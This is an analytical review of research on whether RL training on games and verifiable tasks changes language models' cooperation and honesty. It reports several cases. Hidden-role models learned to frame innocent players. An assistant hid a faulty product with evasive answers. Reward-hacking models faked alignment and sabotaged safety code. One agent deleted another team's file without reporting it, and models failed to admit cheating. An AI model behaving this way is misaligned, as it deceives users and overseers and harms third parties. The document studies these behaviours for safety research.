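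Dealing with a stranger's agent is much closer to the training than chatting with the user is. It usually involves offers, limits and a possible agreement, even if nobody computes a score, and the user would want the model to keep their maximum price private. We should therefore expect negotiating skill to carry over better to this setting. That skill would not necessarily make the model fairer to the other side, whose interests the reward ignored.

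Pretraining data contains a lot of conversation, which might also help skills transfer to it. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports that skills transfer well between mathematics, programming and science because these subjects are common in pretraining data, while training on abstract logic, which is rarer there, brings little benefit elsewhere. But law and medicine are also common in pretraining data, and Hu and colleagues found that training on mathematics and programming did not help with either.

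Training on varied tasks may teach a model when each habit is appropriate. The model that learned all six negotiations in the best order could bargain hard over a price and still divide camping supplies sensibly. But the prompt in those negotiations specifies the model's role and options, while in a conversation the model often has to work out whether the other person is a rival, a partner or the user it is supposed to help.

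## Whether models learn to cooperate or only to win

A model that plays Werewolf gets the same reward whether it wins as a villager, by telling its teammates what it knows, or as a werewolf, by turning the group against innocent players. GRPO credits every turn of a won game, so it reinforces both kinds of behaviour.

Better play is therefore not evidence of a more cooperative model. The same problem arises with Hua and colleagues' negotiators, which earned more after learning not to concede easily. A model rewarded for winning may have learned to be open with its partners, which would be valuable in ordinary conversation, or it may have learned to say whatever suits its role, in which case its honesty depends on whether it sees the listener as a partner or an opponent. To find out which it learned, researchers have to look at what the model says in the games and how it behaves outside them.

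### Three games for training and three for testing

He and colleagues did both, using SocialGym, a collection of 22 social games. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on Werewolves, Undercover and Insider, and held out Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon. In each game, a larger side has to find one or two hidden players. In Undercover, for example, most players share a secret word and two have a slightly different one. In Chameleon, one player doesn't know the secret word and has to blend in with those who do.

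The model first imitated turns from 292 games that stronger models had won. During RLVR it played one seat, next to frozen copies of the fine-tuned model, against Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger open model from Google. The reward depended on which side won. In the tests, the model controlled its whole side. These are its win rates against Gemma, in percent:

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Trained games | Held-out games |
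|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3 | 38.6 |
| Untrained, with a strategy guide in the prompt | 41.7 | 42.8 |
| After fine-tuning | 56.7 | 39.7 |
| After 180 steps of RLVR | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| After 240 steps of RLVR | 85.6 | 44.7 |
| Second run, 180 steps | 81.4 | 38.1 |
| Ten lighter runs, 240 steps (average) | 75.0 | 45.8 |

Fine-tuning improved scores on the trained games by 23 points but on the held-out games by only 1. RLVR improved scores on both. In the price negotiations in the previous section, by contrast, imitation seemed to produce most of the transfer.

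However, 54.4 percent is a best case, because the researchers report the main run at its best point on the held-out games. When they repeated the run, the held-out win rate reached 51.4 percent after 60 steps and then fell to 38.1 percent, slightly below the fine-tuned model. The ten lighter runs, which used half as many games per step, are a fairer guide because nobody chose when to stop them. All ten ended above the fine-tuned model, with an average gain of 6 points. The main recipe produced similar gains with other model sizes: 4 points at 1.7 billion parameters and 7 points at 32 billion. A developer who tried this should probably expect a gain of about 6 points, rather than 15, in new hidden-role games.

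The transfer was also mostly limited to games of this kind. He and colleagues rated the models against nine others in 17 competitive games. The 4B model's overall rating rose, but the gain came from the hidden-role games. Its ratings did not change significantly in bluffing games, social-strategy games or normal-form games (those defined by a table of payoffs, such as the prisoner's dilemma). The ratings measure success rather than generosity, so they might not have revealed a more cooperative model, but they also show no sign of a general social skill.

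The researchers also tried letting the model control its whole team during training. It did as well on the trained games, at 80.3 percent, but reached only 46.7 percent on the held-out ones. That lies between the results of the two single-seat runs, 54.4 and 38.1 percent, so the difference between the two methods could easily be chance. The researchers conclude that training in a single seat works better, which would make sense, since a model that can't control its partners has to make itself understood. When one model controlled both sides, its output broke down after about 90 steps.

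### Why another team found winning a poor teacher

Zhang and colleagues also rewarded wins in hidden-role games, and found learning unstable. Several features of the newer experiment may have made it steadier. Before RLVR began, He and colleagues fine-tuned on winning turns, which cut incoherent speech from 17 to 5 percent, so it would have decided fewer games. They also compared eight plays of the same arrangement, with the same roles and seats, which removes much of the luck from the comparison. They measured progress on fixed arrangements, whereas Zhang and colleagues reported average rewards from training, which can fluctuate for reasons other than progress.

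The two papers disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both find that a reward for winning can make a model win more. Zhang and colleagues asked whether that reward reliably teaches players to work out who is who, and He and colleagues' held-out results are unreliable too.

### Openness and framing

The larger side won more because its players coordinated. After 180 steps of RLVR, 64 percent of their votes in held-out games went to a hidden player, up from 47 percent after fine-tuning. In Werewolves, Seers, the villagers who can check one player's role each night, announced their findings in 63 percent of speeches, up from 35 percent. In 37 of 60 games, all the villagers voted for the same werewolf on the first day, and they won 36 of those games. With the fine-tuned model, villagers did this in 15 games and won 9 of them.

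The hidden players changed how they deceived. The share of their speeches that framed a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22 percent after fine-tuning to 34 percent after 180 steps and 40 percent after 240. Meanwhile, statements they knew to be false fell from 13 to 7 percent and white lies from 10 to 3 percent, so a researcher who counted only false statements of fact would have concluded that the model was becoming more honest. Other players can easily check a false claim about an earlier vote, but they can't immediately disprove a remark that someone seems suspicious.

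Coordination and deception also differed in how well they worked against a new opponent. These are the win rates over all six games, in percent. The model had never met Qwen3.8-27B in training:

| Side and opponent | After fine-tuning | 180 steps | 240 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger side, against Gemma | 44.4 | 61.1 | 66.4 |
| Larger side, against Qwen3.8 | 40.8 | 57.2 | 54.2 |
| Hidden side, against Gemma | 51.9 | 74.4 | 63.9 |
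| Hidden side, against Qwen3.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 35.6 |

After 180 steps of RLVR, the hidden side had improved by more than 22 points against Gemma but had not improved against the new opponent, apparently because the model had learned what Gemma would believe. The larger side improved by about 16 points against each opponent, presumably because agreeing on a vote depends mostly on a player's own teammates.

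This is encouraging evidence that cooperation is what carries over. But the teammates in these tests were all copies of the trained model, and in training they had been copies of the fine-tuned version. Nobody tested whether the model could coordinate with another developer's model, which might be less likely to join a vote.

Some of the coordination was also crude. In one game the Seer said that she had inspected one player and that two others were "pushing for Shirley to be targeted", which she found suspicious. The other three villagers, including Shirley, repeated the accusation word for word, so Shirley referred to herself by name. They voted out a werewolf and won. The share of speeches that nearly copied an earlier one rose from 19 percent after fine-tuning to 52 percent after 120 steps. Over the same period, a model judge's rating of how believable the players were fell from 6.5 to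 5.5 out of 10. Both changes had largely reversed by 240 steps in the main run, but the ten lighter runs ended with about half of their speeches copied.

There are also signs that the model learned to share information without learning when it should. In Chameleon, the players who know the secret word must hint at it without giving it away. After fine-tuning, they gave the word itself as their clue 5 percent of the time. After 180 steps of RLVR, they did so 20 percent of the time, and all ten lighter runs also show an increase. Naming the word gives the hidden player the information it needs, so a player that had learned why openness helped the villagers would avoid doing so here.

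Longer training damaged deception more than coordination in the held-out games. Between steps 180 and 240, spies in Resistance went from 52 wins in 60 games to 27, because they often stopped sabotaging missions. One Chameleon, asked to guess the secret word, said it needed to eat some cheese. These failures look like overfitting to the training games, so they aren't evidence that the model had become reluctant to deceive.

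### Honesty with a customer

To see whether any of this affected behaviour outside the games, He and colleagues used AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news. In one of them, a product has a faulty zipper and a customer asks about it. The untrained model said confidently that it knew of no problems. A partial lie in this test means concealing the problem or giving an evasive answer. The table shows how 290 conversations turned out, in percent:

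| Version of Qwen3-4B | Truthful | Partial lie | Outright falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After fine-tuning | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 steps of RLVR | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| After 240 steps of RLVR | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

Outright falsehoods fell by half over the full course of training, but all of the increase in truthful answers came from fine-tuning. RLVR replaced falsehoods with partial lies and produced no statistically significant change in truthful answers. With 290 conversations, the test could have missed a change of a few points in either direction.

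Customers may not benefit from this change. Someone who gets an evasive answer about the zipper may still buy the faulty product, and will find it harder to show afterwards that the assistant misled them. But an evasive answer, unlike a confident denial, can prompt a careful customer to ask again.

He and colleagues see the same preference here as in the games, where hidden players moved from claims that others could refute to accusations that they couldn't. This is plausible, and would mean that a style of deception learned from wins and losses carried over to a conversation about zippers. But RLVR may instead have continued a trend towards saying less, since falsehoods had already fallen during fine-tuning, before there was any reward for winning. The model also took no action on about 4 percent of its turns after RLVR, compared with 0.1 percent before. Comparing a model trained only as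 a villager with one trained only as a werewolf would help distinguish these explanations, because only the werewolf model would have practised deceiving anyone.

AI-LieDar also tests the model only against an opponent, although the games taught it to work with partners too. The assistant's incentive sets it against the customer, as a werewolf is set against the villagers. No test gave it a partner, such as a colleague who needs to hear about a problem the model has found. The model might be more forthcoming with a partner, as the Seers were, and this experiment would not have detected it. For now, the results fit somewhat better with a model that has learned to play its role well than with one that has become more open in general.

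### When cheating on code changes everything else

The changes in AI-LieDar are modest. The best evidence that training on checkable tasks can do more to a model's dispositions comes from programming, where models sometimes pass the automatic checks without doing the task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a model information about such cheating and then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that the company had used to train its real models. The model learned to cheat and was rewarded when its cheating passed the checks.

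The model's behaviour then got worse in ways that the coding tasks had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims, went along with people who had harmful plans, and sabotaged code meant for safety research. Further training on human preferences, using ordinary chat requests, made the model behave well in similar conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

The researchers largely prevented the spread by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It cheated just as readily but showed far less of the other bad behaviour. The rewarded actions were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the spread on their own. One interpretation is that a model which cheats against its instructions learns that it is the sort of system that breaks rules and acts that way elsewhere, while a model that has permission to cheat doesn't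 learn this.

If this result extends to games, the cooperation a model learns in a game may stay there, along with the deceit. The rules of Werewolf permit lying, and every player knows it, so a model rewarded for lying as a werewolf may have no reason to become dishonest elsewhere. Likewise, if a model playing a villager treats openness with teammates only as the way to win, it may have no reason to be more open elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues studied coding, so applying their result to games is speculative, but the idea would be simple to test by describing the same game to a model in different ways during training.

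*Pedagogical Games*, which found fewer harmful actions after training on numerical games, may be an exception. Its rewards were based directly on moral considerations instead of on winning, and a model might interpret the training as being about how to treat others. It would be interesting to know whether the effect persists after telling the model that the numbers are only a game.

Learning to cheat doesn't always change a model's behavior so widely. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and sometimes found new ways to do it in unfamiliar environments. It did not become more broadly misaligned, and its behavior otherwise changed little, except that it sought success where that was fairly easy to get. The Anthropic model had been trained on invented documents before reinforcement learning,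 which may explain some of the difference. At the UK's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, found a limited version of the effect without Anthropic's production tasks.

Supervised fine-tuning can also spread cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that a model trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm also cheated much more on serious tasks. This is a smaller generalisation than going from cheating on code to sabotage, because the model is still cheating.

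Together, these experiments are strong evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can teach a model more than the task itself, and they show that how far the behaviour spreads depends on the details of the training. But they all concern bad behaviour, so they leave open whether good behaviour spreads as easily. Learning to pass tests honestly may not change how a model represents its own character, since people normally expect honest work.

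### Mathematics training and harmful requests

If RLVR generally damaged a model's dispositions, we would expect to see the damage in how the model responds to harmful requests. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues at Amazon looked for such damage and found none. They support this with a mathematical argument and an experiment.

The argument starts from what RLVR would produce if it worked perfectly. With β as the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result for any one prompt is:

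new probability of a line of reasoning = old probability × e^(success rate ÷ β) ÷ constant

The constant only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so training favours whatever tends to succeed and doesn't otherwise distinguish between safe and unsafe behaviour. The proportion of safe lines of reasoning stays the same if safe and unsafe ones succeed equally often. Otherwise it can change, and the paper gives an upper limit on the change that depends on how closely success and safety are related.

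Suppose a model cheats in 10 percent of its attempts at a programming task and always passes when it does, while its honest attempts pass a quarter of the time. Out of 100 attempts, 10 pass by cheating and 22.5 pass honestly. If β is so small that training removes almost all failures, cheating makes up 10 ÷ 32.5, or about 31 percent, of the attempts that remain. If honest attempts also always passed, cheating would stay at 10 percent.

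But the argument treats every prompt separately. Responses to a request for hate speech earn no reward in mathematics training, so the formula predicts that they won't change. In a real model, training on one kind of prompt can change the answers to another. The proof leaves this out, so we need experiments to find out whether cheating on code would lead to sabotage.

Cho and colleagues compared models before and after training on five sets of unsafe prompts, about 1,400 in all, including hate speech and dangerous physical advice. One classifier decided whether each answer was harmful, and another scored it from 0 (safe) to 4 (most harmful). The table gives the average changes with 95 percent confidence intervals:

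| Training | Harmful answers (percentage points) | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| RLVR | −3.2 (−4.1 to −2.3) | −0.02 (−0.04 to +0.01) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | +24.8 (+22.7 to +26.7) | +0.83 (+0.78 to +0.87) |

Models trained with RLVR gave slightly fewer harmful answers than before, while the fine-tuned models gave many more. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. It also counts against the idea that training for correct answers weakens good behavior in general.

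But this comparison probably overstates the difference between the methods. Both fine-tuned models have 32 billion parameters and started from a version of Qwen2.5 that could already follow instructions. Five of the six RLVR models have 7 billion parameters, and three started from base models, which have had no safety training to lose. Refusing a harmful request is also quite different from treating a partner fairly, since a model could refuse every request on the list and still keep all the coins in a game of Trust-and-Split.

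The Amazon and Anthropic results are compatible. Cho and colleagues trained their own RLVR models on school mathematics problems, where there is little to gain by cheating. MacDiarmid and colleagues used tasks in which cheating increased the reward. Which behaviour the checks reward seems to matter more than the fact that a program does the checking. The tests also differ. The Amazon study used single requests, and the Anthropic model could look well behaved in chat while misbehaving as an agent, so tests like Amazon's might have missed the problem.

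### From 0.8 to 62.8 percent

With the leading commercial models, outsiders can only compare finished products. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The rate for each of 20 models is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports most of these figures:

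| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6–44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

Some of the scenarios are close to what people mean by cooperation. In one, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One model deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. A simple check might count the task as complete, even though the agent harmed people who were not part of the conversation.

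These developers all appear to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. If so, the low rates show that such training doesn't have to produce a model that cheats often, even though rewarding a model for passing a check always gives it some incentive to cheat if it can. The high rates show that cheating also occurs outside laboratory experiments and in larger models.

We can't tell from the spread what causes the difference. The models vary in size, data and fine-tuning, and in how carefully their developers closed loopholes in the training tasks. A developer could also get a low rate by training directly against the kind of cheating that Gray Swan tests. Comparing models from the same company removes some of these differences. Google's rates run from 8.0 percent to 62.8 percent, and Anthropic's fell from 14.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. A company's general approach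 evidently doesn't determine the rate by itself, but models from the same company still differ in many ways that outsiders can't see.

Small gaps in the ranking mean little. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so it could be almost level with GPT-6.2 Astra or with Gemini 4 Neon. The rate also depends on the test. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives AISI's rates on cybersecurity tasks as 12.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because AISI tested different models and counts attempts to do something forbidden or outside the task. When AISI questioned the models afterwards,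 they often failed to admit what they had done, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

A low rate may also mean either that the model is unwilling to cheat or that it doesn't notice it could. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* separates these causes by testing models with and without a request to look for loopholes. After fine-tuning on the same kind of examples of cheating, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B each found about 35 percent of 13 new kinds of loophole when asked. When nobody asked, GPT-OSS still used them in about 25 percent of cases and Qwen in under 5 percent, despite their similar skill at finding them. Gray Swan's rates would be much easier to interpret with a second column showing how often each model could cheat when told to try.

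## What cooperation benchmarks can show

Many of the tests described so far count wins or choices between two moves, and could easily miss it if RLVR made a model more cooperative in open-ended settings. Others use richer social situations, unfamiliar partners or joint work on a long task. The studies that introduced these broader tests compared existing models or agents and did not train any model on games, so their results are not direct evidence of transfer, but they help us judge whether such tests could detect it.

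### A contest with unfamiliar partners

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports on a contest held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. Agents took part in simulated social situations, saying in plain English what they wanted to do. A game master, as in a tabletop role-playing game, then decided what happened. There were five kinds of situation:

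- In Pub Coordination, friends who prefer different pubs want to spend the evening together, and a pub may turn out to be closed.
- In Haggling, merchants negotiate the price of fruit.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose between striking for higher wages and earning the day's pay.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders and have to keep their own villagers satisfied.
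- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play a prisoner's dilemma, a Stag Hunt or a game of Chicken.

Teams had two months to practise on public scenarios. The organisers then tested the final entries on 14 held-out scenarios, which kept the same five kinds of situation but changed the time, the place and the number of players.

The organisers introduced new partners in two ways. In "visitor" scenarios, the entry joined a group made up mostly of the organisers' characters and had to work out how the group behaved. In "resident" scenarios, copies of the entry formed the majority and a few outsiders joined them, to test whether the copies would keep cooperating. Some of the organisers' characters were naive altruists, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did. A few of the held-out groups offered no real opportunity to cooperate, so an entry that cooperated with everyone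 would do badly in them.

Every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model from 2024. The teams wrote only the program around the model, which determined, for example, what the model remembered and what it considered before acting. Using the same model for every entry was fair to teams with little money, but it meant the contest compared programs rather than models or training methods. To look for transfer, researchers would have to run one program with the same model before and after RLVR.

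### Low scores and unstable rankings

The organisers write that an entry's score would ideally be the share of players who end up cooperating, but in the contest a language model scored each agent's outcome by standards specific to the situation. The organisers then rescaled the scores so that 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best.

The average score was 0.426, although agents came close to 0.9 in one scenario. Only five of the 25 entries clearly did better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. The top entry's Elo rating was 111 points above the baseline's, which implies that it would do better than the baseline about 65 percent of the time.

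Agents did worse when a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following a convention or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Each of these requirements lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best entries differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion. The worst entries were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

Several teams said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests they had fitted their programs to those scenarios. The rankings also changed with the partners. The entry with the highest Elo rating on the held-out scenarios had the lowest rating in the final, below even the baseline, when it met the other leading entries. Three other ranking methods put it fourth of six. Testing an agent with only one set of partners could therefore mislead a developer about how well it cooperates.

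The contest measured cooperative skill better than disposition. The organisers designed the situations so that an agent usually had to cooperate to get a good result for itself, so a perceptive but entirely selfish agent could do well. One team described its strategy as manipulating its opponents' reasoning by repeating and altering what they had said. If a model scored higher after training, it might have become more considerate or just better at noticing when cooperation benefits it.

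Concordia still differs substantially from an open-ended setting. The organisers decided in advance which behaviour counted as cooperative, and each situation ended with a score. In ordinary conversation, people often have to work out whether there is a conflict and what would resolve it. The contest also had no human players, and Suh and colleagues found that an assistant can improve greatly with simulated people while real people notice no benefit. A higher Concordia score after RLVR would show that some of what the model learned had carried over to a new kind of social simulation. That would be more than most experiments on transfer have shown, but it would not show that the learning had carried over to ordinary conversation.

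### From economic games to scientific teamwork

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tests whether a model's choices in simple games predict how well it works in a team. In the study, 41 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters played six economic games. Each model then ran a small research group of four teams, which prepared a dataset, built statistical models, evaluated them and wrote a report. The teams shared one budget, so a wasteful team could leave too little for the others.

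GPT-5.4-mini judged the reports for accuracy, quality and completeness. On a sample of 50 reports, its ratings differed from those of human experts by about 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The table shows how much each outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1, changed for a model that was one standard deviation higher on a game measure:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
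|---|---|---|---|
| Units withdrawn for team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Effort when the lowest effort counts | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Giving to own group in a public goods game | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |
| Giving to avert a shared disaster | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| Taking from a common pool | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Taking from a common pool, with punishment | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |

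In these figures, more cooperative models did not consistently do better science. Models that gave more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports. Models that made more effort in the second game wrote more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality.

The team production game was the most consistent predictor, since models that withdrew more did worse on all three outcomes. In this game, two teams of five share 200 units. Each worker can withdraw up to 10 units, at a cost of 1 point each, to improve the quality of their own work. A team's output is:

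output = 1,000 × share of units left × product of the five workers' quality

Quality is the number of units withdrawn divided by 10. Every worker receives 20 points if both teams reach an output of 50. If all ten workers withdraw 6 units, each team produces 1,000 × 0.7 × 0.6⁵ = 54, and each worker gets 14 points. If they all withdraw 5, both teams fall short of 50 and each worker loses 5 points. If they all withdraw 10, both teams reach 50, but each worker gets only 10 points. A low withdrawal can therefore mean either restraint or failing to do one's share, so even the best predictor is hard to interpret as a measure of cooperation.

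The large opposite effects of the two common-pool games on quality are also suspicious. The two measures describe almost the same behaviour, and regressions often produce large, opposite effects when predictors are closely correlated. A model one standard deviation higher on both measures would gain only 0.651 − 0.520 = 0.131 in quality.

Kumar and colleagues controlled for model size, whether the model was a reasoning variant, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. They conclude that cooperative disposition is distinct from general ability. That may be right, but the analysis overstates the strength of the evidence. A model's game scores are the same in every research task, so the 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions provide only 41 independent sets of game scores. The regression has no term for other differences between models and treats repeated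 results from one model as independent, so the reported intervals are probably much too narrow.

### Why a good predictor can be a poor training target

Even if scores on these games reliably predicted teamwork, that would not show that training on the games improves teamwork. A vocabulary test may predict which students write good essays, because students who read a lot tend to do well at both. Memorising the words on the test would raise students' scores without improving their essays much. Similarly, models that play these games well may have had better general training, which also improved their teamwork.

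Training a model on the games could even make its scores on them worse predictors of how it cooperates elsewhere. After RLVR on Hi-ToM, Sarangi and Salam's model answered many more Hi-ToM questions correctly but did no better on a held-out test of the same skill. A model trained on the team production game might likewise learn to withdraw exactly 6 units without learning anything about sharing a research budget.

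Kumar and colleagues made one change to the agents themselves, prompting them to think about what other players believed and wanted. This brought the agents' play closer to the best outcome for everyone. The same kind of prompt made the scientific reports slightly more complete but not detectably more accurate or better in quality. Prompting differs from training, but this result suggests that what improves cooperation in games may do little for a real task.

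The results are still useful for choosing between models. One round of all six games took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for a single research project. A company could use the games to decide which models to give a longer trial, as long as nobody had trained the models to do well on the games.

### The same model in different stories

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested how much nine models' choices depend on the situation, using a set of repeated two-player games called MoralSim. Each model played a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game, and each game had a neutral version and three versions with a moral story. In one story, business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings honestly. In another, competing companies decide whether to make a household cleaner safe for the environment. In the third, two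 AI companies can gain an advantage by violating their users' privacy.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the privacy story, two companies compete for 100 new users. If both respect privacy, each gets 50. If only one violates privacy, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. If both do, there is a scandal and each gets 30. The prompts did not give the models a goal.

The next table shows how cooperatively each model behaved, averaged over both games. For the prisoner's dilemma, the score is the percentage of cooperative moves. For the public goods game, it is the percentage of its money that the model contributed:

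| Model | Neutral version | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8 | 76.3 |
| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 68.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 | 55.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.9 | 48.7 |
| o3-mini | 20.1 | 46.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6 | 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0 | 7.9 |

Every model cooperated more when the story had a moral side, but GPT-4o's score rose by 48 points and Qwen3-235B's by only 8. All of them cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, partly because a player must either cooperate or defect in the prisoner's dilemma but can contribute just some of its money in the public goods game.

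In half of the configurations, the simulation ended early if the model's earnings fell below a threshold. All nine models behaved less morally under this threat. Among the four models that Backmann and colleagues compare in their main text, the threat had the largest effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though whether the opponent cooperated had an even larger effect on Claude.

Most models behaved best in the contract story and worst in the privacy story. This order is ethically strange, because breaking the contract hurts only the other player, while violating privacy hurts users who have no say in the game. A likely reason is that the players are partners in the contract story and competitors in the other two. If so, a model that treats its partners well could still ignore outsiders affected by its decisions. A test that involves only two players would not detect this.

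### Cooperation that helps nobody

The contest ran on a 2024 model, and the nine models in MoralSim were all available by May 2025. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) provides results for newer models, from October 2026. Six players each started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, a disaster could wipe out all their savings. The researchers varied the probability of disaster from 0 to 100 percent.

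If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 of their 40 units and keeps 20. At a 10 percent risk of disaster, a group that contributes nothing keeps an average of 0.9 × 40 = 36 units per player, so reaching the target isn't worth it. It becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above 50 percent. When there is no risk, contributing costs the player money and benefits nobody.

Six copies of each model played together. The table shows the average number of units each player contributed, with the original prompt and then with a neutral prompt that told players to care only about their own payoff:

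| Model | Original, no risk | Original, 10% and 90% risk | Own payoff, no risk | Own payoff, 10% risk | Own payoff, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

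With the original prompt, four of the five models contributed even when there was no danger, which neither caution nor generosity can explain. They seem to have contributed a share by default, or in Grok's case almost everything, regardless of whether it would help. When asked separately, three models could usually identify which strategy paid more at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the risk. A benchmark that only counted contributions would have rated most of these models as very cooperative.

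Success with copies of the same model is also weak evidence of success with other models. Groups of six Gemini players always reached the target for their shared pool. When Huynh and colleagues replaced one of them with Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually contributed its share for nine rounds and then nothing in the last, leaving the pool just short. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 did better with a Qwen player because they contributed slightly more than necessary. An agent that will work with other companies' agents therefore needs to allow some margin for their mistakes, and it can't learn to do that from partners who always contribute exactly their share.

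### The argument against simple games

These results support a broader argument that cooperation in games is weak evidence of what agents will do in real situations. Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test, and complex scenarios make it hard to separate willingness to cooperate from reasoning ability. Simpler games give results that are easier to interpret, but behaviour in a very simple game may not carry over to a complex situation.

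Behaviour also depends strongly on framing. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single prisoner's dilemmas in Li and Shirado's study and about half the time in most of CoopEval's single games, but it scored only 20 percent in MoralSim's neutral version. These figures don't contradict each other, because the games, instructions and opponents differed, but nobody could use any one of them to predict how GPT-4o would treat a stranger's agent. Models have probably also been trained on many discussions of the prisoner's dilemma, because it is so famous, and they may repeat a familiar answer that has no bearing on other situations.

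An agent may also cooperate only because it hasn't worked out its own interests, a problem that came up with the public goods games too. In Huynh and colleagues' game, agents contributed even when there was no risk, which shows how easily developers could mistake such cooperation for a safe disposition.

Proponents of this argument would rather study the separate properties that make cooperation succeed or fail. These include whether an agent keeps a promise when it would gain by breaking it, can tell whom to trust, follows a group's norms, and supports sanctions against those who break them. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and separately study how it affects groups of agents. They could then use complex simulations to check their predictions rather than as the main test. However, the approach depends on having the right list of properties, and an important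 one could be missing or badly defined.

### How much the tests can still tell us

The tests seem to measure real differences between models, even if the scores are unstable. In MoralSim, the moral stories changed every model's score but hardly changed the order of the models. The rank correlation between the two columns of the MoralSim table is 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. DeepSeek's models were near the bottom in both columns, and they also cooperated least in Li and Shirado's single games. There are exceptions. For example, DeepSeek-V3 contributed slightly more than GPT-4o in the repeated public goods game of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues.

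When Backmann and colleagues paraphrased the prompts without changing the situation, the morality scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by an average of only 1.8 percentage points. This suggests that the models were responding to the situation rather than the wording, though the test covered only two configurations. People also treat a business partner differently from a competitor, so some of the variation between situations is reasonable behaviour rather than noise.

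Framing is also less of a problem when researchers compare a model before and after RLVR on the same stories, because the effect of each story largely cancels out. Researchers would need many stories, because training might change behaviour towards partners but not towards competitors. SocialGym's held-out games allow this comparison for skill at hidden-role games, and Concordia could allow it for a wider range of social situations.

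That would still not explain why the model cooperates. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) proposes experiments in which different motives would lead to different choices. For example, researchers can vary whether the other agent will find out what the model decided. A model that helps only when the other agent will know is probably hoping for something in return. If it helps just as much in secret, that explanation becomes less likely. Researchers can also pair a model with a copy whose interests conflict with its own. A model that cares about its group should keep helping the copy, while one that helped only because they had the same goals should stop.

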